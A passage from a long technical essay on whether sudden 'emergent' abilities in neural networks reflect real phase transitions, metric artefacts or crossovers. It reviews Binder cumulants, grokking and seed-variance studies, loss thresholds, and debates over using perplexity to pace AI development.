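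But a small crossover can look like a transition. Suppose we add a slight tilt, −0.01m, to the second-order energy. The table compares the susceptibility at r = 0.

| Λ | Without tilt (transition) | With tilt (crossover) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 68 | about 7.5 |

At Λ = 100, a few dozen runs are not enough to tell the two mechanisms apart. The required size depends on the tilt, which an experimenter usually doesn't know.

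We also have to measure fluctuations in the right quantity. Suppose the total loss on an answer, S, differs between seeds by 5%. Exact match, exp(−S), then differs by about 0.05·S·exp(−S), which peaks at 1.8 percentage points when S = 1, regardless of answer length. If we treat the length L as the system size and multiply the variance of exact match by L, the peak grows in proportion to L, as it would at a first-order transition.

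### Crossing Binder cumulants

The Binder cumulant, named after the physicist Kurt Binder, describes the shape of the distribution of the order parameter:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets denote an average over runs. If m follows a normal distribution centered on zero, ⟨m⁴⟩ is three times ⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. If m has the same nonzero magnitude in every run, U is 2/3, even if its sign varies.

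For the second-order energy, U depends only on r√Λ, so at r = 0 it equals 0.27 at every size. As the system grows, U falls toward 0 if r is positive and rises toward 2/3 if r is negative. If we plot U against r for several sizes, the curves cross at the threshold, so we can find it without knowing any exponent.

In a crossover, the tilt gives every run a nonzero m. As the system grows, U approaches 2/3 on both sides, so the curves have no crossing that persists in large systems. They may still seem to cross at small sizes, where the tilt has little effect.

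U dips below zero at a first-order transition. Suppose most runs are close to m = 0 with variance 1/Λ, and a small share are at m = ±1, as in the earlier first-order energy near r = 1. The runs at ±1 contribute far more to ⟨m⁴⟩ than to ⟨m²⟩². When their share is about 1/Λ, U reaches its minimum of roughly 1 − Λ/12, which is about −7 for Λ = 100 and −82 for Λ = 1,000.

A negative value alone does not show that a transition is first-order. Jin and colleagues also found negative dips in the four-state Potts model, and *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a slight one at a quantum transition where the distribution has a single peak. That dip stopped deepening as the system grew, whereas a dip at a first-order transition should keep deepening.

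The values 0 and 2/3 also depend on the order parameter being equally likely to be positive or negative, but many measures of a neural network's internal state are always positive. Bi and colleagues therefore call their cumulant "Binder-like" and use it mainly to look for crossings.

The loss is always positive too, but a cumulant of the loss can still help. Mueller and colleagues use one for the energy of their magnet. If a system switches between two states with losses E₁ and E₂, its minimum is

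1 − (1/12)·(E₁/E₂ + E₂/E₁)².

If the losses are equal, the cumulant's minimum is 2/3, which is also the limit at a continuous transition. In Lavie and colleagues' copying network with softmax attention, the two squared errors are 0.74 and 0.38, so the cumulant should fall to about 0.50 at the threshold. For a weaker transition, in which the losses differ by only 10%, the minimum is 0.664, and distinguishing that from 0.667 would take very many runs.

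### Measuring something other than the score

All these tests are more convincing with an order parameter that doesn't come from the score we want to explain. For the copying network, this can be the attention to the previous token. If exact match alone causes the jump, the attention should change smoothly while the score rises steeply. In a first-order transition, the attention should jump too. Bi and colleagues exclude training loss and test accuracy as order parameters because these quantities measure the network's output, not its internal state.

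However, an internal measure can also mislead. It may contain a threshold or a steep function, in which case the argument about changing the score applies to it too. Even a smooth internal measure doesn't prove that the metric caused the jump. In Barak and colleagues' parity network, the relevant weights grow continuously during the plateau, but the squared error would show almost none of this progress. An internal change may also have little effect on the score, as in Cui and colleagues' counting task, where two different solutions are both nearly perfect.

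The two mechanisms can occur together, as they do in random 2-SAT, a problem from logic. Each of n variables is true or false, and random conditions of the form "x or y" must all hold at once. As the number of conditions passes n, the probability that some assignment satisfies them all drops from 1 to 0 in the large-system limit. Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues, in *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition*, proved that the transition is continuous. They defined an order parameter that grows from zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold, with the same exponents as percolation. The system therefore has a real transition, with a kink in the order parameter, and the jump appears when we measure only whether all the conditions can be met.

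The final table lists what each mechanism predicts for large systems. The entries for metric-induced sharpness assume that the underlying loss is smooth.

| Signature | Metric-induced | First-order | Second-order | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new inputs | smooth | usually jumps | usually has a kink | smooth |
| Continuous, strictly increasing change of score | can make the rise gradual | cannot remove the jump | can hide the kink | can make the rise gradual |
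| Relative width as size grows | constant, or shrinks as 1/ln L | shrinks as 1/N, or more slowly with random data | shrinks as another power, such as N^(−1/3) | levels off above zero |
| Exact match follows from per-token accuracy | yes, if errors are independent and equally likely | possibly, but per-token accuracy jumps too | possibly, but per-token accuracy has a kink | possibly |
| Runs at the threshold | one group | two groups with an increasingly empty gap | one broad group | one group |
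| Hysteresis after long waits | no | yes | no | no |
| Susceptibility of the order parameter | no growing peak | peak grows in proportion to size | peak grows as a smaller power of size | peak levels off |
| Binder cumulant | no lasting crossing | dip that keeps deepening | curves cross at a fixed value | no lasting crossing |
| Internal order parameter | smooth | jumps | continuous with a kink | smooth but may be steep |

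## Have those signatures been found in trained networks?

Researchers have found several of these signatures, but never all of them in one kind of network. In transformers that learn modular addition, the cumulant curves for different sizes cross near the same point, as expected at a transition. In language models, runs that differ only in their random seed can split into those that have an ability and those that lack it. Most of this evidence has more than one possible explanation, and the experiments on language models did not test whether a transition narrows with size.

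### Modular addition with larger primes

Bi and colleagues came closest to testing for a transition the way a physicist would. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo a prime p, treating p as the system's size and the fraction of the p² possible sums used for training as the control parameter. Modular addition is the standard example of grokking, but they compared networks at the end of training, so the study doesn't test the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

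The order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is. Bi and colleagues fed held-out sums into the network and calculated how much its activity varied along each direction. They then divided the variation along the top five directions by the variation along all the others, and took the logarithm. If the top five account for 90% of the variation, the order parameter is ln 9, or about 2.2. It should be high in networks that have learned the rule, because they represent numbers with a few regular wave patterns.

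For each combination of prime and training fraction, they trained 50 networks with different seeds. They first swept a wide range, then examined the threshold more closely in a second sweep.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Networks | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Crossing point of the cumulant curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
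| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter rose more steeply for larger primes, and the crossings did not drift significantly with p, which is much better evidence than a single steep curve. The location of the threshold is less certain because the two sweeps' estimates differ by 0.028, more than the spread in the second sweep. The first sweep had no training fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so its crossing point depends on interpolation. Bi and colleagues counted only the main cluster of crossings. All 50 networks in each condition trained on the same sums, so the study didn't measure how much the threshold varies between random training sets.

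To test for a crossover, they fitted two formulas to the peak in the fluctuations as a function of p. One was a power of p, which keeps growing, and the other was A(1 − e^(−bp)), which levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares such fits. Both formulas have two adjustable constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on how well they fit. With one peak per prime, a difference of 11.4 means that the levelling formula had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and a difference of 16.8 means that it had 16 times as much.

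That counts strongly against this particular formula, but Bi and colleagues tested no other model of a crossover. The formula can't grow faster than linearly in p, so it would fit badly if the peak did, whatever the reason. The primes also span only a factor of 7.5. A crossover whose peak levels off at p = 1,000 could look just like a power law over this range, as the slightly tilted energy did at small sizes.

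Their susceptibility is also unusual, because they multiplied the variance of the order parameter by the number of seeds instead of by the system's size. The number of seeds was always 50, so the growth they found with p is growth in the variance itself. In the standard theory, the variance would stay level at a first-order transition and shrink at a second-order one. The growth suggests that the scale of the order parameter increases with p, which is possible because the logarithm of a ratio has no upper limit. Some of the growth may come from this increase in scale and not from a transition.

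The order of the transition is unresolved. In the second sweep, the cumulant became negative for the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition. But the 50 networks at those sizes formed a single group rather than the two expected at a first-order transition. With so few networks, one outlier can make the cumulant negative. For example, if 49 networks have an order parameter of 1 and the last has 4, the cumulant is −0.2. Comparing pairs of sizes also failed to determine ν, because the estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0.

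### Critical exponents from one size

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, tried another way to get the exponents of grokking. Near a continuous transition, physicists can merge neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and calculate how the interactions between blocks differ from those between the original parts. The exponents follow from that difference. Hidden units in a network have no positions, so Chen and colleagues arranged them in a line, with strongly interacting units close together, and merged them in pairs.

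Researchers calculated five exponents from 30 networks with 500 hidden units each that learned addition modulo 97, and from additional runs with other amounts of weight decay. The calculated exponents agreed within 1–10% with those they fitted directly to the training curves.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The main experiment used only one prime and one network size, so it can't show whether grokking becomes sharper in larger systems. The method also requires nearby units to interact much more strongly than distant ones, but the closest pairs interacted only about twice as strongly as the farthest. In the standard theory, merging pairs multiplies small changes in the interactions by factors of the form 2^y, which are always positive, but one of the two factors that Chen and colleagues found was −1.62.

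*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares eight model sizes. It measures bursts of change in the gradients during training and fits the largest burst as proportional to model size raised to a power D. D was below 1 before the network generalized and rose above 1 as it did. But D would also cross 1 if it rose gradually, so the crossing alone doesn't distinguish a phase transition from a gradual change.

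### Two groups of runs

Most plots of ability against model size use one network per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that failed almost completely and one that did well.

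As the networks got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped from near zero to a high value, but the average score and the share of successful runs (those scoring above 20%) mostly grew gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs with three layers still failed, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

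Chance can produce a jump. Suppose the probability of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive network sizes. If we train one network of each size, there is a 54% chance that the results will switch exactly once, from failure to success. The switch can come after the first, second or third size, and we learn little from it about where the probability changes.

The networks still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the answers. This score changes continuously if the loss on each token does, so the two groups do not come from the exact-match metric.

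They found something similar in larger language models. Training these from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixes of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group near zero even at 10%. In the smaller model at 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

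However, a model guessing among four options would score 25%. A score near zero means the model did not answer with a valid option. The groups therefore differ mainly in whether the model has learned the format of the test, and less in what it knows. The runs also share most of their original weights, so they may vary less than models trained separately from the start.

In another experiment, the failing runs had clearly learned a different rule. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. With six layers, most of the 80 networks followed the correct rule on every test sentence, but some followed the wrong one throughout. With three layers, the networks formed a single group that got about 70% right.

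Zhao and colleagues found that, over a range of sizes, some networks succeeded while others of the same size failed. Neither simple explanation fits these results. If a nonlinear score caused the jump, networks of the same size should have similar losses, and the two groups should merge when compared by loss. If every network had to pass the same sharp threshold, nearly all networks below it should fail and nearly all above it should succeed.

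The two grammar rules resemble competing states, which could still explain this if many networks got stuck in the old state. The experiments did not include either test that would check this: enlarging the task separately from the network to see whether the range with two groups shrinks, or training the failing runs for much longer to see whether they eventually succeed.

### Sudden learning at random times

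Training time matters because a network that fails a test may pass it a few thousand steps later. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs for each size, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training.

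One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. So even if each model learns suddenly, the share that has learned by a given step can rise gradually with size.

Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two saved copies of the model. This probability is a continuous score for a single token, so the jump can't come from requiring an exact match over a long answer. But a plot of probability can hide progress that a plot of the loss would show. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on a 0–100% plot, although it cuts the loss in half, from 9.2 to 4.6. Showing that the loss also jumps would require plotting it for the same tokens.

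The internal evidence is stronger. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of a model that had just learned a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, for the 16 attention heads with the largest effect. This recovered most of the missing performance, although everything else in the model was unchanged. Zhao recommends this sort of intervention in *From Approximation to Emergence*. However, Baherwani's team chose the heads by their effect on the same example, which makes the result look better than it would on new examples.

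They also trained a one-layer transformer on a task with 16 input bits and 16 output bits, where each output depends on the parity of three inputs, this time plotting the loss. For each output bit, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drop they examined closely came when two attention heads began attending to the correct inputs. When they pushed the attention towards those inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. A nonlinear score can't explain these drops, but they occur over time in networks of one size, so they don't establish a transition in the large-system limit.

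### A phase transition in a small Shakespeare model?

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, using five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but they report that the generated text changed abruptly between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

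Hong and Hong split the generated text into windows of 21 words and count the correct words in each. Their main order parameter is the variance of these counts divided by the mean, which equals 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words, this ratio started near 1 and ended below 1, and for incorrect words it did the reverse. They interpret this as a sign that the model had reorganized how it forms words.

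But the same reversal would occur if words were independent and became correct more often. If each word is correct with probability q, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. For incorrect words the ratio is q. If q rises from 5% to 80%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.95 to 0.20, and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.05 to 0.80. The reversal can therefore occur without any reorganization, even if q rises smoothly.

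This calculation doesn't explain all of the study's results. For correct words, the difference between the whole distribution of counts and the one expected for rare events also peaked at the same epochs. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the study uses a form of exact match despite its argument that its measures avoid the problem with exact match.

Hong and Hong also suggest that the temporary increase in errors shows the model crossing a barrier, as at a first-order transition. They trained only one size of network, leaving finite-size scaling to future work, and did not test for hysteresis. Their five seeds are too few to check whether the runs fall into two groups. They found a change in generated text that doesn't show up in the average loss, which is compatible with either mechanism.

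### A threshold in the pretraining loss

The best-known argument that metrics can't explain every jump in language models comes from a 2024 paper by Du, Zeng and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss (the average prediction error on the training text) instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on twelve benchmarks throughout training.

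On each benchmark, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

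Du and colleagues checked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The average probability of the correct answer stayed near chance until the same threshold, but the Brier score was already improving before it. Du and colleagues discount this improvement because the score was still no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. But a smooth curve can cross 0.75 without changing direction there, so the Brier score adds little evidence of a threshold.

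The results measured by the probability of the correct answer seem to rule out the simplest version of the metric explanation for these two tests, but they don't establish a transition in the loss. Scores rose gradually beyond the threshold, so there is at most a kink, and a smooth crossover could look the same. The threshold also appears in the score as a function of the loss, while the loss itself kept falling without a jump.

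*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a later paper, offers another reason for the flat part of such a curve. It groups questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on hard questions first gets worse and then improves, while performance on easy questions improves, gets worse and then improves steadily. The two trends cancel out at first, and average performance rises sharply when performance on the easy questions starts to improve again.

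Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment is also evidence against the claim that the loss determines the score, though it isn't conclusive. Across the 80 runs, the training losses formed one smooth group while the MMLU scores formed several. A steep enough threshold in the loss could split one group of models into two, but Du and colleagues found a gradual rise above the threshold, which would not normally do that. They also had only one long run for each of their three main model sizes, so they couldn't see how much models with the same loss differ.

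Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the nature of emergence, which he says lies in how simple parts cooperate. Even if he is right about what the word means, we still need measurements to find out whether a given ability appears through a loss transition.

### Measuring one success in 100,000 attempts

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. They let a model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two answers were right, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%.

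One study trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If the success rate follows the exact-match formula exp(−c/N^a), then plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N gives a straight line with slope −a. The plots were nearly straight for writing computer programs, reasoning about dates and guessing film titles from emoji. For the emoji task at least, a well-known example of an emergent ability, the usual curve had a flat part because the test was too small to measure the models' real success rates.

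Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. In five of them, the line bent downwards, meaning the score improved faster and faster compared with the formula. They call this bend "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks lacked measurements for the smallest models, which had no successes even at the limit.

Suppose a task has several steps that must all be right, and the loss on each step falls as its own power of N. The loss on the whole task is then a sum of power laws, and its curve on a log-log plot provably flattens as N grows rather than steepening. The steps that improve fastest soon contribute very little to the sum, so the overall rate of improvement approaches that of the slowest step. If all the steps improve at the same rate, the curve is a straight line.

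Their own explanation is that a model has more than one internal circuit for the task, and its success rate is that of the best one. Suppose one circuit has a loss of 6/N^0.1 and another has 18/N^0.5, with N counted in multiples of the smallest model. The second becomes better than the first above about N = 16. At N = 80, the first would succeed 2% of the time and the second 13%. The model's progress speeds up at the switch even though each circuit improves smoothly at its own constant rate.

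A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the straight line did, which is not surprising because it has four adjustable constants instead of two. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial and did not look for the circuits inside the models.

Differences in difficulty between questions could produce the same bend. Hu and colleagues averaged over 20 questions per task, assuming they were about equally hard. Suppose instead that the loss varies between questions according to the exponential distribution used earlier, and falls with the same exponent a on every question. The apparent exponent of the average score is then about 0.14a when that score is 0.1%, and 0.39a when it is 10%. The apparent exponent rises almost threefold because the easiest questions produce nearly all the early successes, and the others start to contribute later. Plotting each question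 separately would show whether the acceleration is real, and Hu and colleagues did fit questions individually for other tasks.

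## Does knowing the mechanism make a jump predictable?

If exact match turns smooth progress into a jump, then in favourable cases a researcher can forecast the jump by measuring the smooth progress. Suppose the researcher has only the two smaller models from the earlier table, with per-token losses of 1.00 at 1 billion parameters and 0.32 at 10 billion. On 20-token answers these models score about zero and 0.2%, so both appear to fail. But extending a straight line through the two losses on logarithmic axes gives predicted losses of 0.10 at 100 billion parameters and 0.032 at 1 trillion. For those losses, the exact-match formula gives scores of 14% and 53%.

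The forecast is still useful with small errors. If the researcher estimated the exponent as 0.45 instead of 0.5, the predictions would be 8% and 41%, both too low but far better than extrapolating from scores near zero. A 10% error in the total loss on an answer changes exact match by at most about 4 percentage points.

But a smooth loss need not continue along a straight line. In the earlier example with two internal circuits, each circuit improves at a constant rate, but someone who had tested only models up to 16 times the smallest size would predict a 2% success rate at 80 times the smallest size, where the actual rate would be 13%.

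Arithmetic also suits this method unusually well, because each sum has one right answer and its digits are the parts of the task.

### When nobody knows the parts

In the 2023 Windows on Theory post, Barak accepts that a different metric can remove many jumps, but denies that all emergent abilities are therefore a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several steps right in a row, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. If we knew the steps, we could predict success on the whole task by multiplying their success rates, as for coins that must all land heads. But we may not know how to split a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. So even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute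 cannot.

A forecast can be far too high if it leaves out one skill. If researchers think a task needs three skills, and a model has each at 90%, they will predict a success rate of 73%. If the task also needs a fourth skill, which the model has at 1%, the actual rate is 0.7%. The ability to combine skills, which was almost absent in the experiments with digit strings, is easy to overlook.

Measuring token probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because most hard tasks have many correct answers. The loss on a reference solution gives only the probability that the model will write that exact text. For a 300-token proof with an average loss of 0.5 per token, this probability is about 10⁻⁶⁵, even if the model usually proves the theorem in other words. An unsolved problem has no reference solution.

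Repeated sampling, which Hu and colleagues used, partly avoids this problem because it requires a way to check answers but no knowledge of the parts. If the loss on the whole task falls as a power of model size with exponent 0.5, a model about 280 times smaller than the one that succeeds half the time will succeed once in 100,000 attempts, which repeated sampling can detect. A 100-question test can barely detect a success rate of 1%, which the task reaches in a model only 44 times smaller. But sampling gives no warning if small models never succeed, and the trend bent upwards in five of the eight tasks where Hu and colleagues found unusual patterns. Barak's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that small models never solve and for answers that are hard to check.

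### Wrong options that compete with the right one

Multiple-choice tests have known answers and usually need no long output, yet their scores are also hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute within each family.

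They began with the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Grading each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

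The grade depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability among the wrong options. When the correct option out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6.

Training can raise the probabilities of right and wrong options together. Suppose that at three successive model sizes the correct option has a probability of 1%, 4% and 16%, and its strongest rival has 0.5%, 8% and 10%. Both rise at every step, but the answer is graded right, then wrong, then right again. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options do tend to rise together. But the first doesn't precisely predict the second, because for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

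The Brier score correlated with compute about as weakly as the rescaled probabilities did, because it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore remove a jump without being easier to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out when averaged over many questions, since moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them competes with the right answer. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that the average is unpredictable. The gaps between right options and competing wrong ones can be erratic on single questions while their overall distribution shifts smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not try to forecast averages. Krajewski and colleagues forecast them on benchmarks that included multiple-choice tests, with an average error of 2 percentage points.

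### How often does the loss predict the score?

That success may owe something to the choice of benchmarks and to leaving out models near chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took a broader set of 46 tasks from an earlier project and looked at whether scores followed a simple formula such as

score = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where x is the model's loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve, which they call breakthrough scaling.

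The 39% measures how often one common forecasting method works. Among the remaining 61%, only the tasks with breakthrough scaling resemble sudden jumps, and other methods might have forecast some of the tasks in this group. For example, exact match on long answers can produce an S-shaped curve, which a researcher might predict from per-token losses but not by fitting this formula to the flat part.

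The method also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

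Whether a trend appears also depends on how the test is run. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the second project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Some developers, including those of Meta's Llama 3, forecast in two steps. They predict the loss on the task itself from compute, then convert that loss into a score, so they don't have to choose an unrelated text to measure loss on. But unless they can convert the loss with a formula such as the exact-match one, they have to fit the conversion to models that already score above chance. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

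### Jumps that come without warning

A loss transition seems instead to imply that nobody can see the jump coming. Lavie and colleagues argue this for the first-order transition in their copying network, saying that it gives no precursor signal and that its onset is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". A second-order transition, by contrast, comes after growing fluctuations that researchers could in principle monitor. The worry is that a model could acquire a dangerous ability before its developers have prepared for it.

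The solvable models confirm the difference in warning signs. At a fixed system size, the variance of the order parameter is inversely proportional to the curvature of the energy. In the parity machine with two hidden units at high noise, the curvature is 1 − x/2.47, so the variance doubles by halfway to the threshold and reaches ten times its original value at 90% of the way and a hundred times at 99%. With three hidden units, the curvature at zero overlap is 1 for every x, so the variance stays constant and gives no warning.

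The table compares four of the models. The thresholds are the points at which the best state changes.

| Model | Transition | Growth of the variance before the threshold | Threshold from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine, two hidden units | second-order | without limit | x = 2.47 |
| Parity machine, three hidden units | first-order | none | x = 4.55 |
| Binary perceptron | first-order | 7%, starting from x = 1 | x = 1.696 |
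| Copying with softmax attention | first-order | 2.6-fold, starting from 100 sequences | 276 sequences |

Theory gives a threshold for every model in the table, whether or not a warning precedes the jump. For the copying network, Lavie and colleagues derive a formula that uses only the sequence length, the vocabulary size, the noise level and the scales of the weights. In the main experiment it predicts a jump at about 252 sequences, somewhat below where the trained networks jumped, and it also tracked the jump at other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. The onset is therefore predictable from a theory of the task, though not from watching the network alone.

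Some first-order jumps come with a warning. A large network stuck in the old state jumps only when the old valley disappears. As that point approaches, the valley flattens and the fluctuations grow, much as they do before a second-order transition. In the copying network, the variance at 290 sequences would be 4.4 times its value at 100. The parity machine with three hidden units shows no such warning, because its old valley never disappears.

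Growing fluctuations are also hard to use. With ten networks at each dataset size, as in the copying experiments, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 47%, so a doubling is easy to miss. Before the network has learned the ability, researchers also have to know which order parameter to measure.

Computing a threshold requires even more knowledge. To use the formula for copying, we have to know that the network must copy the previous token, and to use the perceptron formulas, we have to know what kind of rule the teacher follows. This is again Barak's problem of having to understand the task's structure before any model can do the task. Where networks of the same size succeed or fail depending on the random seed, even a complete theory could give only a probability of success.

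### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, whether loss tracks abilities became a practical question for AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how many tasks it solves.

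OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extrapolated the earlier trend would have missed this sevenfold acceleration. The acceleration does not contradict the smooth power laws, which relate loss to model size, data or compute rather than to time.

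Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from the exchange: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

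The gap also appears in other models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose base versions have the same perplexity, a combined benchmark score rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate is nearly the same whether perplexity is measured on code or web text, but Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

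These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss had about the same scores. Their models shared a training recipe, so the loss could be used to measure training progress. It can't be used this way once developers change what happens after pretraining.

Pachocki recognises both problems. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the post's list of challenges for the proposal includes advances outside pretraining and the gap between perplexity and actionable evaluations. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

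Even without reinforcement learning, the total loss is a poor measure of any one ability. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, learning one more rare skill hardly changes the total, and a slight improvement on common words could lower it just as much. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore have different skills. To track a particular ability, developers would need to measure the loss on tasks that require it, both before and after reinforcement learning.
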